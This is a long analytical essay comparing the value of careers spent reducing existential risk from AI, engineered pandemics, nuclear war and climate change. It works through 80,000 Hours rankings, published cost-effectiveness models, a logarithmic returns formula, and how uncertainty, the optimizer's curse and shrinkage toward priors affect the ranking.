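Someone starting a climate career now might also become influential only after the best opportunities have gone. Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, told 80,000 Hours that much of climate policy and technology could be largely settled within 10 to 15 years. People tend to have most influence after at least a decade in a field. An experienced engineer who could move from another industry into cement would lose much less time.

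## How do the four compare side by side?

In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored ten problem areas on its points scale, and AI came first. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, it scored as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last. 80,000 Hours fully "recommended" only AI, the promotion of effective altruism, and research on how to set priorities, so none of the other three risks was in the top group. (80,000 Hours now says that pandemics have also been a top issue since 2016, so it may have promoted them later that year.)

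### From scores to a single list

80,000 Hours also summed up its ratings in words, which didn't show how large some of the differences were. OmariZi, an Effective Altruism Forum user, noticed that it described the impact of AI as "very large" and that of both nuclear security and factory farming as "large". Factory farming ranked below nuclear security even though it was more neglected. 80,000 Hours replied that the order was partly an overall judgement and that its numbers were more informative than its words. It rated AI and factory farming about equally neglected and solvable, but it thought the AI problem was 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale.

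80,000 Hours has changed its view of nuclear war a good deal. The scoring tables in *A framework for comparing global problems*, mostly written in 2017, give eliminating both nuclear war and pandemics as an example of a 10% reduction in extinction risk. 80,000 Hours now puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%. If that is right, pandemics would have to account for nearly all of the 10%, about three times Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics.

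The present list has an order but no scores. In June 2025, as 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* explains, it merged its separate categories into one ranking and made nuclear weapons part of a broader problem, conflict between great powers. By March 2026 the order was:

1. AI systems that seek power against human interests
2. people who use AI to seize power
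3. catastrophic pandemics
4. a group of newer concerns, mostly connected with AI
5. war between great powers
6. factory farming
7. the suffering of wild animals
8. easily preventable diseases in poor countries
9. climate change

80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that this order is wrong in some ways. One staff member said, in a reply to the forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, that their own judgement has an outsized influence on the order. That person uses each earlier list as a starting point for the next, so AI's long run at the top is weaker evidence than a series of fresh assessments would be.

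*Best problems to work on?*, a blog post responding to an early version of the ranking, put nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. Its author reasoned that a nuclear war could start at any time, while people still had some years to prepare for the worst biological dangers. AI might still come first for a specialised research group, because so few people were working on it. The argument from urgency is much weaker now that AI is advancing so quickly.

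### Resilient foods against AI safety

Published calculations that compare work on different existential risks are rare. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with research on foods that could keep people alive during a nuclear winter. People could produce these foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from gas-eating bacteria, with little sunlight. The comparison leaves out efforts to prevent nuclear war, which already receive billions of dollars a year.

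The model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times. For resilient foods, Denkenberger and colleagues ran it with two sets of inputs. One set drew on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Sandberg chose the other. The average values differ most on how much a disaster would damage humanity's long-term prospects:

| Input | Survey-based set | Sandberg's set |
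|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Share of long-term potential lost if food production fell by a tenth | 13% | 0.03% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Cost of the preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

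The AI inputs were the same in both versions. On average they imply an existential risk of about 5%, a field of 500 researchers by the time AGI arrives, and a 3% reduction in that risk if the field's work doubled. Each added researcher costs $6 million over a career and counts as 2.3 researchers, because newcomers draw in others. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 10 microdooms per career, similar to the 6.6 calculated earlier for a 10% risk and 1,100 workers.

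Resilient foods came out ahead in every version. The table shows how many times more cost-effective they were than AI safety, with the model's confidence that they were ahead at all:

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey-based set | Sandberg's set |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

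These percentages measure confidence only if the model and its inputs are sound. The survey is a weak basis for them because only 8 of 32 researchers replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the non-profit that promotes resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours their result.

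Even with the more cautious inputs, Sandberg rates nuclear war as far more dangerous than Ord does. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war at 5% per century, which works out to about a tenth of Sandberg's yearly rate. Ord's figures also imply a 2% chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's potential, compared with Sandberg's 7% loss. Ord's estimate of AI risk is nearly twice the one in Sandberg's model. Using Ord's figures throughout would divide Sandberg's ratios by about 65. The average dollar would then do about six times more good in AI safety than in resilient foods, but the next dollar would still do slightly more good in resilient foods.

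The next dollar spent on resilient foods has such a high estimated value because people had spent less than $1 million on them at the time, while the model assumes $3 billion for AI safety. The AI safety field has also grown from the assumed 500 researchers to about 1,100 in 2025, which lowers the value of adding another.

Even if resilient foods are the better use of the next dollar, nuclear risk as a whole doesn't necessarily deserve more people than AI. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues reached a similar result for preparations against the loss of electricity and industry, but still concluded that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.

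### A model that divides donations

Rethink Priorities has built a broader model, which divides money among charitable funds. In May 2026 it launched a donation fund that follows the model's results (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Three of the recipients work on risks compared here: Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risk. The others work on global health and animal welfare. The model did not yet include climate change at the launch.

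For each fund, the researchers estimate how much good the next dollar would do and how quickly that benefit would fall as the fund received more money. For catastrophic risks, they measure the good in expected years of life saved, over six periods that run from the next five years to more than 500 years away. They then score the funds under several worldviews, which differ on questions such as how much distant benefits matter and how acceptable it is to gamble. The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score after each step to reflect diminishing returns. There is no agreed way to compromise between worldviews, so the model averages the results of nine methods.

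Some worldviews include a chance that AI will soon cause a catastrophe and undo much of the good that other funds achieve. If that chance is 10%, the model cuts the score of every fund outside AI safety by 10%. A 10% cut to a nuclear project's value matters little when estimates for two risks differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

The model's recommended split between funds is hard to turn into advice for one worker. A fund may receive a small share because its work is less valuable, or because it quickly runs out of good projects. If the money were divided perfectly according to one worldview, the next dollar would do equal good in every fund that received any. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* also warns that the choice of inputs can greatly change how much money goes to catastrophic risks. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* puts the first distribution at a little over $700,000.

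### One formula for all four risks

The logarithmic formula used for each risk so far also allows a direct comparison of the four. Dividing its result for a 30-year career by 30 gives the risk that one worker-year removes:

*r* × *s* / (30 × *N* × ln 2)

The next table is illustrative. Each cell in the first three rows (*r*, *s* and *N*) lists the least favourable value for a newcomer, then a middle value, then the most favourable. The middle probabilities are all Ord's, so they at least come from one person using one scale. Most of the other values are estimates discussed earlier for each risk, but two are assumptions. The 10% for pandemics is three times Ord's figure, roughly the margin of error he allows, and the figure of 1.6 million climate workers assumes that a tenth of climate finance counts as relevant effort.

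| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 0.38%, 10%, 25% | 0.01%, 3.3%, 10% | 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.55% | 0.001%, 0.1%, 1% |
| Share removed per doubling | 1%, 5%, 10% | 1%, 5%, 10% | 1%, 5%, 10% | 1%, 5%, 50% |
| Present workforce | 10,000, 3,000, 1,100 | 100,000, 10,000, 160 | 100,000, 10,000, 300 | 16 million, 1.6 million, 100,000 |
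| **Microdooms per worker-year, least favourable values** | 0.0002 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000000003 |
| **Microdooms per worker-year, middle values** | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.0000015 |
| **Microdooms per worker-year, most favourable values** | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

With the middle values, a year of work on AI averts ten times as much existential risk as a year on engineered pandemics and about 330 times as much as a year on nuclear war. Climate change is last by a wide margin. The gaps have different causes:

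| Compared with AI | Total gap | Part due to a smaller risk | Part due to a larger workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 10 times | 3 times | 3.3 times |
| Nuclear war | 330 times | 100 times | 3.3 times |
| Climate change | 53,000 times | 100 times | 530 times |

Nuclear work trails almost entirely because Ord thinks nuclear war is so unlikely to be an existential catastrophe. Using the tournament specialists' extinction figures (0.55% for nuclear weapons and 3% for AI) with the same workforces shrinks the gap between AI and nuclear war from 330 times to 18 times. Climate change's low position depends more on the size of its workforce, so a new risk estimate would change it less.

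The gap between AI and pandemics is small enough that changing how we count workers can reverse it. The middle value of 10,000 workers for pandemics comes from converting about $1 billion of useful spending into workers, while the 3,000 for AI is closer to a count of people. If we count only specialists (1,100 in AI safety and 160 in biosecurity), a worker-year averts 0.2 microdooms in AI and 0.5 in biosecurity. For nuclear war, counting only the 300 independent specialists gives just 0.008 microdooms per worker-year.

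The middle estimate for every risk is that doubling the effort would remove 5% of it, so solvability causes none of these gaps. But nobody has shown that the four are equally solvable. If doubling the effort removed half of the nuclear risk, one more nuclear worker would be about ten times as valuable as in the table, but still far less valuable than one more in AI. The same change for pandemics would be enough for one more worker there to match one in AI.

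### Counting deaths among people now alive

For people who care more about preventing deaths than about humanity's eventual recovery, expected deaths may be a better measure than microdooms.

The forum post that guessed a price of $25 billion for removing 1% of biological risk used the same price in a rough calculation for nuclear war. It assumed a 40% chance of nuclear war within 100 years and 5 billion deaths if one happens, so the cost of saving one life is

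$25 billion ÷ (5 billion × 1% × 40%) = $1,250

The post puts the cost of saving a life at $375 for work on AI risk and $1,000 for work on biological risk. GiveWell's estimate for good global health charities was about $4,500. On these numbers, work on all three risks looks worthwhile even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

However, the order depends on prices for which there is hardly any evidence. The AI figure assumes that $3 billion would remove 1% of the risk, compared with $25 billion for nuclear war. The calculation also combines a 40% chance of *any* nuclear war with a death toll that fits only a full-scale one. The table shows what happens if we use the same price for every risk, and then also use Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war:

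| Cost per life saved | Forum post's figures | $25 billion for 1% of any risk | The same, with a 5% chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $375 | $3,100 | $3,100 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | $10,400 | $10,400 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $1,250 | $10,000 |

Nuclear war moves from last to first when the prices are equal, but falls almost back to last with the smaller chance of a full-scale war. The $375 figure for AI could be badly wrong, since Denkenberger and colleagues' model gives a range of $16 to $12,000 for each life saved by AI safety work.

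The logarithmic formula also works for deaths if expected deaths replace the probability of existential catastrophe. The next table assumes that an existential catastrophe from AI or an engineered pandemic would kill all 8 billion people, and that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion. For climate change it uses 20 million deaths, roughly what the projections for heat-related deaths imply at 2.7°C of warming. The workforces and the 5% per doubling are the middle values from before.

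| Risk | Expected deaths this century | Deaths averted per worker-year | Gap with AI, in deaths | Gap with AI, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 800 million | 640 | – | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 270 million | 64 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Nuclear war | 250 million | 60 | 11 times | 330 times |
| Climate change | 20 million | 0.03 | 21,000 times | 53,000 times |

AI is still first, but nuclear war has drawn level with engineered pandemics, because a war from which humanity recovers now counts.

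The pandemic figure is too low, because it leaves out engineered pandemics that would kill many people but not everyone. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum in the tournament's definition. The superforecasters' medians then imply these expected deaths by 2100:

| Risk | Counting extinction only | Counting all catastrophes | Increase |
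|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 million | 44 million | 1.5 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.8 million | 7 million | 9 times |
| Nuclear war | 6 million | 37 million | 6 times |

Counting lesser catastrophes raises the importance of pandemics and nuclear war relative to AI. If such catastrophes killed 2 billion people on average instead of 800 million, nuclear war would account for about 85 million expected deaths and AI for about 65 million. AI work might still be the better choice for a newcomer, since fewer people do it.

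All of these figures overstate the deaths among people alive today. Most of today's adults will have died of other causes before the end of the century, so a disaster in 2090 would mainly kill people not yet born. Counting only people alive today would lower the figure for climate change most, because its effects build up slowly, and the figure for AI least if the danger comes soon. 80,000 Hours thinks that if AGI arrives as early as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly remain its top issues even if it had no concern for future generations.

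### What an ordinary cost-benefit test would support

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore future generations. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth building. They put a value on a small reduction in each citizen's risk of death and compare the total with the project's cost. Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

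This test is much easier to pass than a comparison with the best charities. Suppose a US agency would pay up to $10 million to prevent one American death. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if nuclear work costs $10,000 per life saved worldwide, it costs about $250,000 per American life. Work on engineered pandemics costs about the same according to the table above, and AI work costs less than $100,000. All three would pass even if the true costs were ten times higher.

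Passing the test doesn't show where one more person should go, because a worker has only one career, whereas a government can fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs. The argument does show that someone can support work on these risks without believing that the distant future matters enormously. Shulman and Thornley recommend the argument to people who do believe this, because voters could accept a policy based on it, and that policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one designed to protect the far future.

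### If later centuries are dangerous too

A count of microdooms also leaves out how much humanity's future is worth. People who prioritize existential risk often assume the future could be so vast that even a tiny increase in the chance of reaching it is worth a great deal. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that high estimates of the present risk undermine this argument if the risk stays high in later centuries.

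Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is *r* in every century, and a century of human life has a value of *v*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last another 1/*r* centuries on average, so its future is worth *v*/*r*. Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, and the gain is

*f* × *r* × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

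If the risk is the same every century, it cancels out of the calculation, and even removing all of this century's risk would gain only the value of one century. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, which is Ord's estimate for this one, survivors can expect about six more centuries rather than millions of years.

If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, a risk's share of the total matters more than its absolute size. Ord's estimate of AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters', but AI makes up 60% of Ord's total and 38% of theirs. A worker who removes a given fraction of AI risk would therefore achieve only about 1.6 times as much on Ord's figures as on the superforecasters'.

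The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next century or so. If the later risk is *q* per century, the gain becomes *f* × *r* × *v* / *q*. With a risk of 1 in 6 now and 1 in 10,000 later, protecting this century is worth about 1,700 times as much as it would be if the risk never fell.

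People who hold this view hope that humanity will settle other planets, become wiser, or build safe AI that helps prevent other disasters. Thorstad doubts that these arguments justify expecting such a large and rapid fall. A colony on Mars might survive a nuclear war on Earth, but it would offer less protection against a hostile AI, and later inventions could bring new dangers. The fall would also have to come soon, because if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century for ten more centuries, humanity would have only a 16% chance of reaching the safe period.

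Thorstad's objection matters most for comparisons with other good causes. If the population stays at 8 billion, a century contains about as much life as 11 billion people living to 70. Using the middle estimate for AI, one worker-year is then worth about 5,500 lives if the risk never falls, and about 9 million if the time of perils ends after this century. At $4,500 per life, donating $100,000 to a global health charity would save about 22 people. The AI worker-year is therefore worth about 250 times as much as the donation in the first case and about 400,000 times as much in the second. If the middle estimate were a thousand times too high, the donation would do more good in the first case, but the AI worker-year would still be worth about 400 times as much in the second.

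The objection has much less effect on the comparison among the four risks. Every existential catastrophe would destroy the same future, so if that future is less valuable, the value of preventing each one falls in the same proportion. Work on pandemics remains a tenth as valuable as work on AI. Nuclear work becomes more valuable relative to AI work, since most of the harm nuclear war is likely to do falls on people in this century. If we add deaths this century to the value of the future, AI work is about 330 times as valuable as nuclear work when the time of perils ends soon, 80 times when the risk never falls, and 11 times when the future counts for nothing.

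The value of preventing a catastrophe may depend on which risks remain afterwards. If someone prevents a nuclear catastrophe in 2030, humanity may still face a later danger from AI, whereas safe AI might help to end the time of perils. But on Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI, the later danger lowers the value of the nuclear work by only a tenth, because humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving it.

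## How easily does uncertainty overturn the ranking?

AI leads engineered pandemics by 10 to 1, nuclear war by 330 to 1 and climate change by 53,000 to 1, but these ratios come from multiplying guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Whether this ranking is right depends on how wrong the guesses are and whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Only the ratios matter

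Total existential risk drops out of the comparison between two risks. If the total is *R* and one risk accounts for a share *w* of it, that risk's probability is *R* × *w*. Dividing the logarithmic formula for risk A by the same formula for risk B removes *R*, along with ln 2 and the length of a career, and leaves

value of a worker on A / value of a worker on B = (*w*A / *w*B) × (*s*A / *s*B) × (*N*B / *N*A)

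where *s* is the share solved per doubling and *N* is the workforce. Two people who put the total risk at 1 in 6 and 1 in 60 should therefore rank the risks in the same order if they agree on these three ratios.

Shares have to add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. If AI and pandemics were the only risks and their shares moved from 50/50 to 80/20, the ratio between them would go from 1 to 4, although neither share changed by more than a factor of 2.5. With more risks, the effect is similar. If AI's share rose from 60% to 80% while pandemics and everything else each fell from 20% to 10%, AI's share would go from 3 times the pandemic share to 8 times.

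Separate estimates for each risk can break this rule without anyone noticing. Hazem Hassan, the Pennsylvania student who wrote *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, pointed out that someone using separate calculators for AI and biosecurity could assume in each that the other risks were much larger. A single calculator for all the risks would expose the contradiction.

The tenfold gap between AI and pandemics depends on six inputs, three for each risk. If all six were off by a factor of about 1.5 in AI's favor, an extra worker would actually be equally valuable in both areas. To eliminate AI's lead over nuclear war, all six inputs would have to be off by a factor of 2.6, and for climate change by a factor of 6.

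### How often would the order reverse?

Errors rarely all point the same way, so we can ask how likely a reversal is. Suppose that each input follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a 90% chance of lying between a tenth and ten times its estimate, and that the six errors are unrelated.

Tenfold steps are the easiest unit for this calculation. Each input's 90% range extends one step either side of its middle value. On a bell curve, that distance is 1.645 standard deviations, so each input has a standard deviation of 1/1.645, or 0.61 steps. The ratio between two risks depends on six inputs. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which gives 0.61 × √6, or 1.49 steps.

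An advantage of 100 to 1 is two tenfold steps, or 1.34 standard deviations. About 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point on one side, so there is about a 9% chance that the cause that appears to be behind is really ahead. An advantage of 10 to 1 is 0.67 standard deviations, and the chance of a reversal is 25%. The 90% range for AI's estimated 10-to-1 advantage over pandemics runs from 2,800 to 1 in favour of AI to 28 to 1 in favour of pandemics.

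This table gives the chance of a reversal for several gaps, with better and worse knowledge of the inputs:

| Gap in the middle values | Each input known within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 16% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 to 1 (AI and pandemics) | 8% | 25% | 32% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.2% | 9% | 18% |
| 330 to 1 (AI and nuclear war) | 0.02% | 5% | 13% |
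| 53,000 to 1 (AI and climate change) | almost 0 | 0.08% | 1.6% |

An uncertainty of a factor of ten seems about right on average, but it doesn't fit every input. Counts of the AI safety workforce mostly agree within about a factor of three, while counts of the effort on pandemics run from 160 people to the equivalent of 100,000. Mistakes can also exceed a factor of ten. Hassan's misattributed 0.75%, for example, was too low by a factor of 33.

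The lognormal curve also allows impossible values. With a middle estimate of 10% for AI risk and a tenfold range, it gives a 5% chance that the true probability is above 100%. The figures in the table are therefore rough, particularly for the widest ranges.

### Errors that move together

An error that multiplies all the risk estimates by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who were pessimistic about one risk tended to be pessimistic about the others too, but if someone's figures are all too high by a factor of five, the ratios between them are still correct.

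Some errors partly offset each other within a single risk. People who think an AI catastrophe is nearly certain often believe safety research can do little about it, so their high *r* comes with a low *s*. Similarly, an estimate that counts more people as working on a risk should also use a higher *s*.

Errors in the shares can compound. If the estimate of AI's share is too high, the estimates for the other risks are probably too low, and both errors skew the comparison in the same direction.

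| How the errors are related (each input within a factor of 10) | Chance that a 10-to-1 gap reverses | Chance that a 100-to-1 gap reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 9% |
| Each input's errors for the two risks have a correlation of 0.5 | 17% | 3% |
| Both risks have exactly the same solvability | 21% | 5% |
| Whenever one share is too high, the other is too low by the same factor | 28% | 12% |

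Under each of these changes, a tenfold gap could still be reversed, and a hundredfold gap would probably hold. The third row also shows how much confidence in the ranking comes from assuming that all four risks are equally solvable, as the central table does. That confidence is unjustified if their solvability differs.

### How the vaguest estimate can win

The estimates so far are medians, which are equally likely to be too high or too low. Someone who wants to maximise the expected reduction in risk should use the mean instead. The mean can be much higher than the median, because an input that is ten times too low adds much more to the mean than one that is ten times too high takes away.

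With three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the mean is about 19 times the median. (For a lognormal quantity, the ratio is exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm and σ² is 5.88 here.) If every risk is equally uncertain, this ratio is the same for all of them, so ranking them by mean gives the same order as ranking them by median.

The ranking can reverse when the inputs for one risk are more uncertain than those for another. Suppose the inputs for pandemics were uncertain by a factor of 30, and those for AI by a factor of ten. The mean for pandemics would then be about 610 times its median. A worker-year would avert a median of 0.08 microdooms on AI and 0.008 on pandemics, but a mean of 1.5 on AI and 4.9 on pandemics. Switching from the median to the mean would take pandemic work from a tenth as valuable as AI work to about three times as valuable,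 only because its inputs are more uncertain.

This effect comes from very few cases. Even with tenfold uncertainty, the top 1% of outcomes supply more than half of the mean, and the true value has only an 11% chance of being as high as the mean. For AI, a typical case at the edge of that top 1% has a 65% chance of catastrophe, a present workforce of 460, and a one-third reduction in risk from doubling that workforce. But Stephen McAleese's list already contained about 1,100 people in 2025. If the workforce is known within a factor of three, the mean falls from 19 times the median to 9 times. Anyone who relies on means should first remove the cases that the evidence rules out, because they can supply much of the total.

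Averaging the ratio itself is worse. If two risks, A and B, have the same median value and the same tenfold uncertainty, the average of A's value divided by B's is about 360, and so is the average of B's divided by A's. Each risk then looks hundreds of times better than the other. To compare expected values, one has to average each risk's value separately and then divide.

### What if one risk is very likely?

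The total risk cancels exactly only if the separate risks can be added together. Jonas Moss, in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, considers independent risks, all of which humanity has to survive. Moss's example has a 90% risk from AI, a 10% biological risk and a 1% risk from asteroids, so the chance of surviving all three is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 9%.

Suppose a career lowers one of these risks from *p* to *p* − *d*. The chance of surviving that risk rises from 1 − *p* to 1 − *p* + *d*, which multiplies the overall chance of survival by

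1 + *d* / (1 − *p*)

The best career is therefore the one with the largest *d* / (1 − *p*), which may not be the one with the largest *d*. In Moss's example, reducing AI risk by one microdoom is worth nine times as much as reducing biological risk by the same amount. To justify working on biological risk, someone would have to be at least nine times better at reducing it than at reducing AI risk.

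This is because preventing a pandemic matters only if humanity also survives AI, which has just a 10% chance of happening in this example. Preventing an AI catastrophe keeps nearly all its value because humanity has a 90% chance of escaping the biological danger.

The correction is small unless one of the risks is very large. With Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics, an AI microdoom is worth only 7% more than a pandemic one. If the AI risk were 50%, it would be worth almost twice as much. A worker usually removes some fraction of a risk, and the gain from removing a given fraction is proportional to the odds of catastrophe, *p* / (1 − *p*). Raising the AI risk from 10% to 50% therefore makes an AI worker nine times as valuable relative to workers on other risks, not five times as simple multiplication would give. People with very high estimates of AI risk should favour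 AI work more strongly than the share formula implies, if they think the work can still remove the same fraction of the risk.

Moss also shows that uncertainty about *p* and *d* makes little difference if the uncertainties for different causes are independent, because one can then use the average values. A commenter doubted that they are independent, since some questions, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, bear on several risks at once. Moss replied that our uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to our uncertainty about pandemics.

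The tournament's pattern of general pessimism suggests that the commenter was right, but this seems to strengthen the case for working on the larger risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is fragile, in which case AI has a 50% chance of destroying it and pandemics have a 17% chance. Otherwise, neither is dangerous. The average risks are still 10% and 3.3%. If a worker could remove the same fraction of either risk, working on AI would achieve five times as much as working on pandemics, compared with 3.2 times if the risks were unrelated. Pandemic work loses more value because pandemics are now dangerous only when AI is too, so AI may well destroy the world even if a pandemic doesn't.

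### Why the winner usually disappoints

Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest is likely to pick one they have overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With four options, it will average 1.03.

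The disappointment shrinks as the true gaps grow. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, give revised figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of picking the best | Average overestimate of the one picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
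| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With tenfold uncertainty about each of the three inputs, one standard deviation for a single risk is a factor of about 11. If three risks were really spaced 11-fold apart, an estimator would pick the best one 73% of the time and would typically overestimate it by a factor of almost four. If they were about 130-fold apart, the typical overestimate would be a factor of 1.7.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate may be making a good decision and only be too hopeful about the result. When every estimate is equally reliable, the highest one is still the best bet.

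Picking the top-ranked option can be a mistake when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes, half "grounded" and half "speculative". Both groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

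A commenter on the forum post *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried that the curse affects comparisons between cause areas, because people are much less sure about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. The gap in certainty is smaller among the four risks, since all the estimates rest on rough guesses. But the chance of catastrophe has been studied in more detail for climate change than for AI, so the AI estimate could be too high by a larger amount.

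### Should rough estimates be shrunk?

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, meaning what someone would have expected before making the estimate. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky compares a restaurant averaging 5 stars across three reviews with one averaging 4.75 across 200. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones, so the score of a beer with few ratings stays close to the average.

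For estimates with bell-shaped errors, the rule is

adjusted value = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior

*α* = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the true values have a spread of 100 lives. The grounded estimates have errors of 50, so *α* is 0.8, while the speculative ones have errors of 200, so *α* is 0.2. If the prior is zero, a speculative programme must have four times the estimated value of a grounded one to rank equally. With this correction, the evaluator picks the right group 75% of the time instead of about 30%.

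Karnofsky goes further for extravagant claims, arguing that a larger claim can deserve less weight. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth *X*, with an error that is also *X*. The adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. The right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior, so dividing every bold estimate by ten "to be conservative" wouldn't produce it.

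The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates in this way, but that not all quantities follow a normal or lognormal curve. The shape and width of the prior both matter a great deal for extreme claims. Another commenter, David Barry, showed the effect of width using an estimate of $100 per life saved, which he assumed came from the best 5% of charities in its field. A typical charity in the field would save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% spanned a factor of 10 in cost-effectiveness, and for $4,500 if they spanned a factor of 10,000.

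Karnofsky doubted that people could usually write down a good prior for charity, and preferred to use intuition as well as formulas. Existential risk work has no obvious prior either, because there is no list of past careers and the microdooms they averted.

An example with an invented prior shows what shrinking could do. Suppose that work on a typical global problem averts 0.0001 microdooms per worker-year, and that problems vary around this with a standard deviation of one tenfold step. Suppose also that the inputs for AI are uncertain by a factor of ten, but those for pandemics only by a factor of three. Because the estimates are lognormal, the rule applies to their logarithms:

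| Microdooms per worker-year | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Original median | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Weight on the estimate (*α*) | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Median after shrinking | 0.0024 | 0.0033 |
| Mean after shrinking | 0.0096 | 0.0056 |

After shrinking, pandemics rank above AI by the median, because the AI estimate is less certain and shrinks more. AI still leads by the mean, but only by a factor of 1.7, and it leads because the greater remaining uncertainty about AI raises its mean. When values are lognormal, then, shrinking doesn't always count against the more uncertain option. AI's apparent tenfold advantage becomes a close call, and the ranking depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

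### Do the large gaps survive?

One reader replied to *The best cause will disappoint you* that the optimizer's curse matters less than other errors in effective altruists' reasoning because causes differ so much in expected impact. This is at least partly right for the four risks. If all four estimates are equally uncertain and the prior is as wide as in the example, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their order. It reduces the gap between AI and pandemics from a factor of 10 to 3, between AI and nuclear war from 330 to 16, and between AI and climate change from 53,000 to about 170.

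Under a narrower prior, in which the value of work on different problems has a standard deviation of only half an order of magnitude, AI's lead shrinks to a factor of 1.5 over pandemics, 3 over nuclear war and 7 over climate change. The reply therefore depends on assuming that causes differ enormously, which is part of what it is meant to show. The estimates alone can't establish this, because large errors would also make the causes look very different.

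The other reply is that people have to choose anyway. A person who distrusts the figures for AI and takes a job in nuclear policy has still ranked the two, perhaps without saying why. Ranking by intuition instead of calculation doesn't escape the curse either. As titotal notes, intuitive rankings have errors too, and they may be larger.

This argument works well for comparing the four risks, because the estimates for all of them are about equally speculative. It is weaker when one alternative has good evidence, such as distributing malaria nets, because the rough estimate then needs to be shrunk much more than the solid one.

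Karnofsky later suggested weighing the conclusions of several separate lines of reasoning and limiting the influence of any one that is very uncertain, however extreme its claim. Coefficient Giving does something similar by dividing its money among several worldviews, and a commenter who works there said this problem was one of many reasons for doing so. Another commenter objected that the evidence for combining models comes from forecasting, where averaging predictions improves accuracy. If someone averages the models and then maximises expected value, the most extreme model can still dominate the result.

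### How large a difference is worth trusting?

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100, whereas Hassan's hunch was that a factor of five is enough to act on.

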